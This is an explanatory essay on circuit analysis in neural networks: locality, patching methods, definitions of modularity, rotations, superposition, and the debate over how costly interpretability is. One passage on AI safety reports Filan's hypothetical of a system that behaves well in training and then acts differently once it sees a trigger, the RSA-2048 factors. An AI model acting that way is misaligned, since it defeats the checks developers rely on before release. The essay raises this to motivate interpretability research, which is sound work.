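# Are trained neural networks modular enough for circuit analysis?

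## How circuit analysis works and what "modular" means

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The analyst picks one behaviour, such as detecting curves in a photograph or completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the small group of parts in the network that carries it out. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the computations inside networks. Developers design the training process, which produces these computations without anyone writing them by hand.

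Researchers at OpenAI developed circuit analysis around 2020 on networks that classify photographs, and others have since applied it to language models. The method requires locality, which means that an identifiable part of the network computes the behaviour, rather than the whole network at once. People often say that the network must be "modular", but that word has several meanings, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

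### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output is the neuron's activation. Activity in an earlier neuron pushes a later neuron's activation up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's answers fit the training data, without anyone assigning a job to any neuron.

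Researchers did much of the early circuits work on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers respond to things like dog heads and cars. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so what researchers loosely call one neuron is a channel, a set of copies of the same neuron, one for each position.

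Language models use a different design, the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the start of a running total called the residual stream. Every later part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. These parts are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. It calculates a number Aᵢⱼ for how much token i should take from each token j, then adds the weighted mixture to token i's stream. An MLP block is a batch of ordinary neurons that processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

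Because all the parts add to one shared total, a head in an early layer can directly affect an MLP block twenty layers later. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each part to every later part that could use its output. A circuit is a small piece of that graph. The number of parts depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of up to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts when they counted each head and each whole MLP block as one part, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted individual MLP neurons.

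### The original three steps

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the founding essay of the circuits programme, makes three claims that it labels speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The essay compares these with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues said that circuits research could survive if universality proved false, but not so easily if the other two claims did.

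*Transparency and AGI safety*, a later essay on the programme, describes the procedure in three steps. A detector for black-and-white images in InceptionV1 illustrates them.

The first step is to collect data on what each neuron responds to. One way is to run the training images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. Another, feature visualisation, starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the picture to raise the neuron's activation. For channel 222 of layer mixed3a, both methods yield pictures without colour.

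In the second step the analyst looks for neurons with strong connections to this one and guesses at the algorithm they implement. The detector's strongest inputs come from neurons in the previous layer that respond to brightly coloured images, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that almost all of the large weights are negative. The circuit then reads roughly as "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)". Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the constant is 1 and two colour detectors each have a weight of −2:

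output = max(0, 1 − 2 × colour 1 − 2 × colour 2)

The neuron is active by default, and any colour switches it off. When the picture is grey, both detectors are at zero and it outputs 1. If either detector reaches 0.5, the output drops to zero.

The third step is to test the guess. For a single neuron, this mostly means showing it many more images, including synthetic ones. Circuits allow stricter tests, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues went further with InceptionV1's curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. For the black-and-white detector, *Transparency and AGI safety* proposes two deletions. Deleting the colour detectors would show whether they account for most of the detector's behaviour or whether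 many small weights from other neurons matter too. Deleting the whole circuit, and then retraining the network to sort black-and-white pictures from coloured ones, would show whether the network also has this ability elsewhere. The essay reports no results for either test, so the claim that the ability is located in this circuit is still an interpretation of the circuit's negative weights.

### Finding circuits in language models

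*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps in general terms: decompose the network, describe the parts, and validate the descriptions. With language models, though, researchers usually start from a behaviour and search for the parts that matter to it, rather than cataloguing neurons first.

Ablation is the crudest tool. The experimenter switches off part of the model and sees what the model can no longer do, either by setting the part's activations to zero (zero ablation) or by fixing them at their average over many inputs (mean ablation). Mean ablation usually disrupts the rest of the network less, because zero is an arbitrary value that can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. The drawback of both methods is that they remove everything the part was doing. When a model completes "The Colosseum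 is in" with "Rome", it draws on the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation flags parts that handle any of these facts.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with this same prompt. The experimenter first runs the model on a second, "corrupted" prompt that differs from the clean one only in what is being studied, here "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one part's activation with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that part carries information about which landmark it is. Parts that deal with English grammar receive much the same input in both runs, so patching them changes little. The experimenter repeats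 this for every part of interest.

The direction of the swap affects what the experiment shows. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) shows which parts the behaviour needs. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which parts are enough to restore it. If the answer depends on parts A and B together, as in an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, as in an OR gate, denoising finds both, but noising one at a time finds neither. Real models contain something like the OR case, so an important head can look unimportant when it is noised. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

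Patching needs a separate run of the model for every part, which is affordable for a few hundred components and hopeless for a few hundred thousand neurons. Researchers therefore mostly use an estimate, attribution patching. For each part, they multiply the difference between its two activations by the gradient, the rate at which the model's score for the right answer changes as that activation changes:

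estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.5, patching it should lower the score by about 0.5. Estimating effects this way is much faster than patching each part separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that two forward runs and one backward pass (the calculation that yields all the gradients) give an estimate for every part at once.

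The estimate assumes that the model's response is linear, which it often is not. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with true effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, it ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, low enough for a search to leave it out of the circuit. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. Adding a correction for this curvature requires one more backward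 pass and usually helps. In one case it reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%, though large errors remained on factual-recall tasks. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so patching a few components exactly can correct much of it.

Once every part has a score, the last step is to select the highest-scoring parts. Li and Subramani keep the top K% for each example of a task, with K between 1 and 30, and then define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of those per-example lists. Every ranking has a top 10%, so this step returns a set of parts that look important for almost any network, modular or not. Further tests are needed to determine whether the set should be called a circuit.

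Several of those tests compare two circuits, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. For example, if circuit A contains heads 1, 2 and 3 and MLP block 7, and circuit B contains head 3 and MLP blocks 7, 8 and 9, they share two of six distinct parts, so their Jaccard index is 1/3.

shared: head 3 and block 7 = 2; in either: heads 1, 2, 3 and blocks 7, 8, 9 = 6  
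Jaccard index = 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits that share no parts score 0. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of a large model's parts, would score about 0.05.

### Three meanings of "modular"

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no definition of modularity that everyone accepts. The definitions share only the idea that a modular thing can be divided into smaller things. For a trained network, this leaves open whether to divide it by wiring, task or information.

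A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Researchers can measure this from the weights alone, without running the network.

Functional modularity means that different tasks rely on different units. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows its terms from neuroscience, treats it as a matter of degree. A system shows functional specialisation if a given function consistently uses only some of its parts, and counts as modular if the specialisation is very pronounced. Researchers often infer this from activity. For example, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes one modularity score from a network's weights and a second, "functional" score from the correlations between its neurons' activity.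 But neurons can be active together during a task without the task needing them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore tests for modularity by ablation, which means removing neurons and measuring the effect on each task. Under its strictest definition, two tasks are modular if they use separate sets of neurons and removing either set harms only the task that uses it.

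A disentangled representation keeps separate factors of the data, such as an object's shape and colour, in separate units or directions. The term describes how the network stores information, regardless of which tasks use it.

A network can have one of these properties without another. Imagine one that receives two digits and must give both their sum and their difference. One group of neurons processes only the left digit, another processes only the right digit, and the groups meet at the outputs. The wiring is highly modular, and the representation keeps the digits apart. Yet removing either group ruins both tasks, so the network has no functional modularity for these tasks. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that, in practice, a network can have fairly high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity, and that specialisation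 became reliable only when the connections between sub-networks were extremely sparse.

Suppose a network with two neurons must report an object's shape, s, and its colour, c, both as numbers. If we ignore the cut-off at zero, the first neuron could hold s + c and the second s − c. Half the sum of the two neurons then gives s, and half their difference gives c. Each neuron is connected to both inputs and both outputs, so the wiring has no groups. Switching off the first neuron changes the shape answer to (s − c)/2 and the colour answer to (c − s)/2, which are both wrong. This network is therefore not modular by the first two definitions. But its representation is fully disentangled along directions, because the sum of the neurons depends only on shape and the difference only on colour. Someone who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that the two abilities were inseparable, even though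 subtracting half the sum from each neuron erases the shape and leaves the colour answer intact.

*Transparency and AGI safety* uses all three meanings within a few paragraphs. It defines modularity as locality, which is closest to the functional sense. It argues that the second step of the procedure would fail if every neuron had random connections to all the others, which is a point about structure. And it conjectures that stronger AI systems will have more disentangled representations and so be easier to analyse. The two-neuron network shows that disentanglement does not imply locality. It is fully disentangled, but a search for the neurons responsible for shape would return both of them, as would a search for the neurons responsible for colour.

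## Why circuit analysis needs locality

The argument that circuit analysis depends on locality comes from jylin04's 2021 post *Transparency and AGI safety*. jylin04 considered how the first two steps of the procedure would have gone in a less orderly network. If all neurons had responded equally to all inputs, the data from step one would not have shown where to look. If every neuron had random connections to all the others, no subgraph would have stood out in step two.

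Circuit analysis relies on selective responses and sparse connections, and it fails if either is missing. Researchers found enough of both in InceptionV1 to make progress, which jylin04 took as a sign that training produces some modularity even when no one aims for it. But jylin04 left open whether each of the other networks is modular enough.

### Two networks that defeat the method

The two conditions are separate, and a network can meet one while failing the other.

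Suppose a network receives eight numbers, each measuring how strongly one feature is present. Every neuron takes the sum or difference of two neurons in the layer before, plus a constant large enough to keep it above zero. With the right choice of pairs, each neuron in the first layer depends on two features, each neuron in the second on four, and each neuron in the third on all eight. If any single feature goes up by 1, every neuron in the third layer changes by exactly 1, some up and some down. Three more layers of the same kind can recover the original eight numbers, so no information is lost. The wiring is also very sparse, with only two incoming connections per neuron. But the inputs that most activate a third-layer neuron would look arbitrary. An analyst could trace the connections back from any of these neurons without knowing what it was for or why to start there.

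Now suppose a network takes 1,000 pixels as input, each either +1 or −1, and each of its neurons detects one pattern of random noise. Each neuron's weight is +0.001 for every pixel that is +1 in its pattern and −0.001 for every pixel that is −1, and its constant is −0.2.

its own pattern: 1,000 × 0.001 − 0.2 = 0.8  
a typical other pattern: about ±0.03 − 0.2, which the cut-off turns into 0

Step one works here because each neuron responds to one pattern and ignores nearly all the others. Step two finds a thousand weights of identical size. Cutting any ten of them lowers the neuron's response only from 0.8 to 0.79, so no small group of connections accounts for the behaviour. We can still explain the neuron as a template for its pattern, but that explanation covers all thousand connections at once and doesn't identify a circuit.

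### How the search grows

Sparse wiring matters because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Suppose an analyst traces a neuron's inputs back three layers to learn why it responds as it does. If each neuron has five strong inputs, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 paths to consider. If each has a thousand, there are a billion. At one path per second, checking 125 paths takes about two minutes, while checking a billion takes more than thirty years.

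The billion paths run through only 3,000 neurons, and attribution patching scores each neuron without following the paths one by one. But if the neurons are densely connected and their scores are all similar in size, the analyst has no grounds for dropping any of them, and the explanation still has to cover all 3,000.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains why testing a network on many inputs, without studying its wiring, does not get far. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Programmers who reverse engineer software face the same problem, and they get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite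 description, and circuit analysis is an attempt to read them. It saves effort only if the analyst can read a few weights at a time.

### Many small weights

Reading a few weights at a time leaves out the others. For large networks, jylin04 suggested a coarser version of the procedure. It finds tightly connected groups of neurons, records which groups become active on sample inputs, and labels individual neurons only in the most active groups. As with the black-and-white detector, the risk is that many small weights from outside a group also influence it.

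A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with a weight of 1 and a thousand inputs with a weight of 0.05, and every input varies with a variance of 1. If the inputs vary independently, their contributions to the variance of the neuron's total are:

five large weights: 5 × 1² = 5  
thousand small weights: 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5

The five large weights then account for two thirds of the variation, and a circuit made of those five inputs would be a decent approximation. But suppose the inputs all rise by 1 together. Then the contributions to the total are:

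five large weights: 5 × 1 = 5  
thousand small weights: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Now the large weights contribute only a tenth as much to the neuron's input as the small ones do, so a circuit that includes only the large weights leaves out most of that input.

A slight correlation among the small inputs is enough to move the first case towards the second. If their average correlation with one another is just 0.001, the variance they contribute doubles to about 5, roughly what the large weights contribute. At a correlation of 0.01, it is about 27. These figures assume that all the small weights are positive. If half were negative, much of the shared movement would cancel out. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the size of the weights alone whether the small ones matter collectively. That depends on how the inputs vary together on real data, and the most direct way to find out is to remove the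 small connections and measure the change.

### Locality depends on the choice of units

The argument so far treats the neuron as the natural unit of a network. There is a way to test that assumption. Take a hidden layer with no nonlinearity, in which each of 1,024 neurons responds to exactly one feature. Now replace the neurons' activations with 1,024 different mixtures of them, chosen so that the mixing preserves all lengths and angles. Such a change is a rotation (strictly, it may include a reflection), and a matrix Q describes it. If the next layer begins by undoing the rotation, the network's output stays exactly the same:

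original: output = W₂ · W₁ · input  
rotated: output = (W₂ · Qᵀ) · (Q · W₁) · input = W₂ · W₁ · input

Qᵀ reverses the rotation Q, so the two cancel. With a suitable Q, every neuron in the rotated layer responds to all 1,024 features, each with a strength of +1/32 or −1/32. The two networks compute the same function, even though the original layer was as selective as a layer can be and the rotated one completely fails jylin04's first condition.

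Locality is therefore a property of a network as described in particular units, not of what the network computes. For circuit analysis, the analyst must be able to find a set of units, whether neurons or not, that respond selectively and are sparsely connected.

Engineers perform this rotation on real language models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses it to run Meta's Llama 2 models with 4-bit numbers, which take up less memory. A few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest, which makes coarse rounding inaccurate. *QuaRot* rotates the whole stream with a matrix whose entries all have the same size, which spreads the large values evenly over the coordinates, and then absorbs the rotation into the neighbouring weights. Before any rounding, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original, but someone who looked for circuits among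 the stream's individual coordinates would find quite different things in the two models.

The neurons inside the MLP blocks do not change, however. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. A block reads the stream x through one matrix, applies a nonlinearity f, and writes back through another matrix. In the rotated model, the block receives Qx:

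(Q · W_out) · f(W_in · Qᵀ · Qx) = Q · W_out · f(W_in · x)

The rotation cancels before it reaches f, so every neuron in the block has the same activation as before. The output matrix then rotates the result to match the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues also rotated the activations inside the block. This required an extra operation each time the model runs, because there is no weight matrix between the nonlinearity and the point where they rotated the activations that could absorb the rotation.

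### Why a nonlinearity blocks the rotation

The nonlinearity is an obstacle because it acts on each neuron separately. The usual nonlinearity, ReLU, is the cut-off at zero in the neuron formula. Suppose two neurons have totals of −1 and 1 on one input, and both have totals of −1 on another. ReLU turns the first pair into (0, 1) and the second into (0, 0), so later layers receive different values for the two inputs.

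Now rotate the totals before applying ReLU, by replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

first input: (−1, 1) → (0, −1.41) → ReLU → (0, 0)  
second input: (−1, −1) → (−1.41, 0) → ReLU → (0, 0)

Both inputs now produce the same activations. No later layer can undo the rotation, because the information that distinguished the inputs has gone.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a layer's neurons a later layer can undo. Without a nonlinearity, the later layer can undo any invertible mixing of the neurons. With ReLU, it can undo only reordering the neurons and scaling each one by a positive number. Neither change mixes neurons, so a selective neuron remains selective.

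They also tried this on a small image classifier. They applied either a random reordering and rescaling or a random rotation to one layer of the trained network, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data to let them adapt. The network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation. In another experiment, they measured the share of units that matched concepts people recognise. In a standard image network with ReLU, the share fell as they rotated away from the individual neurons. In two networks without a nonlinearity at the point they measured, it did not fall. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity gives neurons their special status, and that the status does not extend to places without one, such as the residual stream.

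Even with ReLU, a network's function does not determine the sizes of its individual weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the function stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. In the earlier example, a neuron's outgoing weight of 0.05 can become 1 if its activations shrink by a factor of twenty. A small weight may therefore belong to a neuron with large activations, and a list of the largest weights partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying each weight by the typical size of the activation it carries removes this problem.

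ReLU also does not force a network to give each feature its own neuron. Olah says only that nonlinearities encourage features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store information in bytes. He acknowledges that many neurons help to represent several features at once. Godfrey and colleagues found indirect evidence that features do not always line up with neurons. They joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another that had started from different random weights. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of neurons at the join, the combined network usually lost less than about 10% accuracy, but a general linear map, which can mix neurons, did clearly better. The two networks had learned similar information but divided it among neurons differently.

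### Is locality enough?

After locating the part of a network that carries out a behaviour, an analyst still has to understand that part. A group of twenty neurons might carry out a whole task and do nothing else, yet remain unintelligible because nobody can tell what any of them represents. If a million neurons served only one task, that task would be perfectly local, but its circuit would be too large to understand.

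Olah goes further and argues that being able to decompose activations into understandable features is what makes the method possible, and that modularity then makes it easier. He again compares this to software. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but one whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings is far harder, because even a simple instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. He adds that once the features are known, every weight becomes a small module, because it connects two things that the analyst understands.

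The two invented networks support Olah's ordering. In the noise-pattern network, every weight links a known pixel to a known pattern, so the analyst's task is tedious but straightforward. The network of sums and differences has very few connections, but they don't help until someone discovers which mixtures to look at. Sparse wiring is still necessary in practice, because no one will read a billion paths, even if each one is meaningful.

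Locality may also be unnecessary for ways of understanding a network other than circuit analysis. Olah gives the example of transformers with attention heads but no MLP blocks, where analysts can use the model's linearity to describe its operations in terms of its inputs and outputs, without interpreting anything in between. Such cases are rare and don't include full-sized language models.

### Would the effort grow too fast?

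Much of the interest in circuit analysis comes from AI safety, where the dispute has largely been about how many resources it requires. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan (2020) wanted developers to be able to check, before releasing a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He doubted that training could settle this, because developers cannot simulate every situation the system will meet. His example was the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. A system could behave well throughout training and then behave differently once it saw the factors. Filan therefore proposed examining mechanisms instead of behaviour, and training networks in ways that make them easier to understand. One of the objections he raised to his own plan was that extracting the necessary information from a typical network might be impossible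 in a reasonable amount of computing time. Even a perfectly modular network would have this problem if its modules were hard to find.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Filan that the general direction was useful but that this route to safety was implausible. He wrote that if networks are "nice and modular", the effort of understanding them grows in proportion to their size and might remain a constant share of the total cost. He thought it more likely that the effort grows faster and takes up an increasing share, because he did not expect interpretable modules to be easy to identify even where they exist. He added that even with proportional growth, an understood system might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one, which he considered prohibitive.

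Sparse wiring slows the growth in the number of strong connections to explain as a network gets wider. When every layer becomes ten times as wide, that number grows tenfold if each neuron still has five strong inputs, but a hundredfold if each neuron draws on the whole previous layer.

Shah later admitted that he had made up the factor of a hundred, and said that an estimate from experience would be much higher. Training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one, which is 50,000 times as much. That figure includes the cost of inventing the method, so later networks ought to be cheaper to understand. Filan also pointed out that training costs grow faster than model size. He estimated from the scaling laws available in 2020 that training cost rises roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.6, which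 Shah found reasonable. A model with a thousand times as many parameters would then cost about 63,000 times as much to train, so the cost of understanding it could grow by the same factor without increasing relative to the cost of training.

This weakens the objection that effort grows faster than size, but it does not answer Shah's doubt about finding the modules. Filan replied that he was working on this problem, by trying to make networks modular and to identify their modules, and that few people had tried hard enough to know how difficult it was. He also expected planning to involve crisper algorithms than image recognition does, so image classifiers might be an unusually hard place to start. Automated methods have since made it much easier to score the parts of a network. They have helped less with explaining what the high-scoring parts do, which accounted for most of Shah's ten person-years.

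### Are there mechanisms to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott question whether AI reasoning happens through specific processes that people can grasp. Filan and Shah mostly took this for granted, but Hendrycks and Hiscott call it just "an assumption". They compare networks to weather systems and brains, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. On this view, researchers should not follow individual neurons, just as meteorologists do not follow individual molecules.

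Their main theoretical argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation that fits in a paragraph. If such an explanation existed, it would suggest that developers could have built a far smaller model. An explanation that keeps only the main features also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The first half of this argument counts against summarising a whole model briefly, but circuit analysts don't need such a summary. Olah had already written in 2022 that people should expect the work to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. A circuit describes only one behaviour, so a model could contain many small circuits and still have no short overall description. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. A tail of small weights may contribute little on typical inputs but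 a great deal on unusual ones, where the activations those weights multiply happen to move together. An analyst who checked a circuit only on typical inputs would miss this.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one task and found a group of parts that seemed to carry it out. Those parts performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so others must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that individual components matter less than their organisation. The Chinchilla result is evidence against a neat circuit for that task. The layer-removal results are weaker evidence, because a model with several local copies of the same mechanism would also keep much of its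 behaviour.

They recommend representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. This approach does not require a capability to sit in identifiable components. However, it still makes an assumption about structure, namely that something like honesty corresponds to a pattern that researchers can find and change without disturbing everything else. This assumption is closer to disentanglement than to locality.

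Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are much more hopeful about the field, agree that locality is an assumption. Their paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists it among four core, often unstated assumptions that guide interpretability research. The other three are that features correspond to directions, that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. They want a mathematical theory to establish when each assumption holds, when it fails, and whether it follows from the training process and the data.

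Of these assumptions, only locality fails in the rotated layer of 1,024 neurons, and only if the analyst treats the neurons as the components. The layer's features still correspond to directions, and each could still be relevant to only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues list a precise definition of features, circuits and mechanisms as an open problem in the field. Without such a definition, analysts have to choose their units before they can find out whether a capability is local in them.

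## What neurons respond to

Neurons are the obvious units to try first, and some are as selective as circuit analysis requires. InceptionV1 has families of curve detectors in which each member is tuned to a different angle. When Olah and colleagues rotated pictures of curves, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Channel 55 of layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation for this channel produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common.

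Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings and has the same value for all of them. A path through four such neurons has 625 possible interpretations.

InceptionV1 has many clean neurons, which each respond to a single feature, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Even apparently clean neurons need careful testing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment that compared the inputs that most activate real neurons with those that most activate random directions. The inputs seemed to share a theme about as often in both cases, so a theme alone is weak evidence that a neuron detects anything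 in particular.

The survey also describes a search for neurons that detect any of more than a hundred properties in the Pythia language models. Some neurons in the middle layers responded to French text. Removing one of them raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the early layers, neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. But for one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly, so the information was spread across several neurons.

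### Five features in two dimensions

The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network trained on invented data. Each input is a list of five numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is zero when the feature is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network has to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct all five:

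hidden = W · input  
output = ReLU(Wᵀ · hidden + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in a plane, and the second line reconstructs the features using the same directions. Some features count for more than others in the training score.

When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

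Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the rest are 144° apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If only A is present, with a value of 1, reading along the five directions gives:

A: 1  
B and E: 0.31  
C and D: −0.81

Everything except A is interference. ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, and a constant of −0.31 removes B and E. This also lowers A to 0.69, but the network can compensate by lengthening all five directions by about 20% and changing the constant to −0.45, so that A comes out as 1 and everything else as 0. Weaker signals still shrink, so an A of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

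The scheme can fail when two features are present together. With the original lengths, if A and C both have a value of 1, the readings are:

A and C: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19  
B: 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62  
D and E: 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5

After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU, A and C have vanished, and the only feature left is B, which was never there.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If they occur independently, the share of non-empty inputs that contain exactly one feature is:

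| Chance that each feature is present | Non-empty inputs with exactly one feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 98% |

A network that drops a feature makes an error every time that feature appears, but storing features in shared dimensions causes large errors only when those features appear together. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, any given pair appears together a hundred times less often, so sharing produces less error overall once features are rare enough. This benefit depends on the ReLU nonlinearity. Without it, the errors of 0.31 and −0.81 would remain even when only one feature was present, and a linear network never reduces its error by storing more features than it has dimensions.

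At most one of the pentagon's five directions can be at right angles to a given hidden unit, however the pentagon is rotated. Each of the two units therefore responds to at least four of the five features, and someone who examined the units separately would call both polysemantic.

Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But only a limited number of features can be present at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved limits for the same kind of readout. With n features in d neurons and well-spread directions, the readout almost always identifies the features that are present if there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. To guarantee this for every possible combination, the limit is on the order of √d, which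 is 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can produce them even when every feature could have had its own neuron. They also form in small networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. The cause matters for analysis because undoing superposition takes more units than the layer has, while undoing a rotation does not.

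### Computing on shared neurons

The pentagon network only stores features, but a circuit has to compute with them, which is harder when they share neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute with.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that sharing neurons can still save many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no features, only a few of which are true at once, and a layer must compute whether both features in each pair are true. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

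Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1. The neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are true, but which ones can't be determined from its activation. A later layer computes whether features 1 and 2 are both true by averaging all the neurons connected to both. If both features are true, each of those neurons has an activation of at least 1. If only one is true, a neuron in the group is active only when its subset includes another true feature, which is uncommon, so the average stays near zero. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features are true at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

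A network with d neurons per layer can imitate a sparse logical circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, if it has extra layers to clean up errors. Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. Finding that such an AND can be read from a trained model is therefore no evidence that it serves a purpose there.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from single logic gates to whole small networks. The number of small networks that fit into one large network depends on total parameter counts, not neuron counts. The original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, and a follow-up post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it with a modified design.

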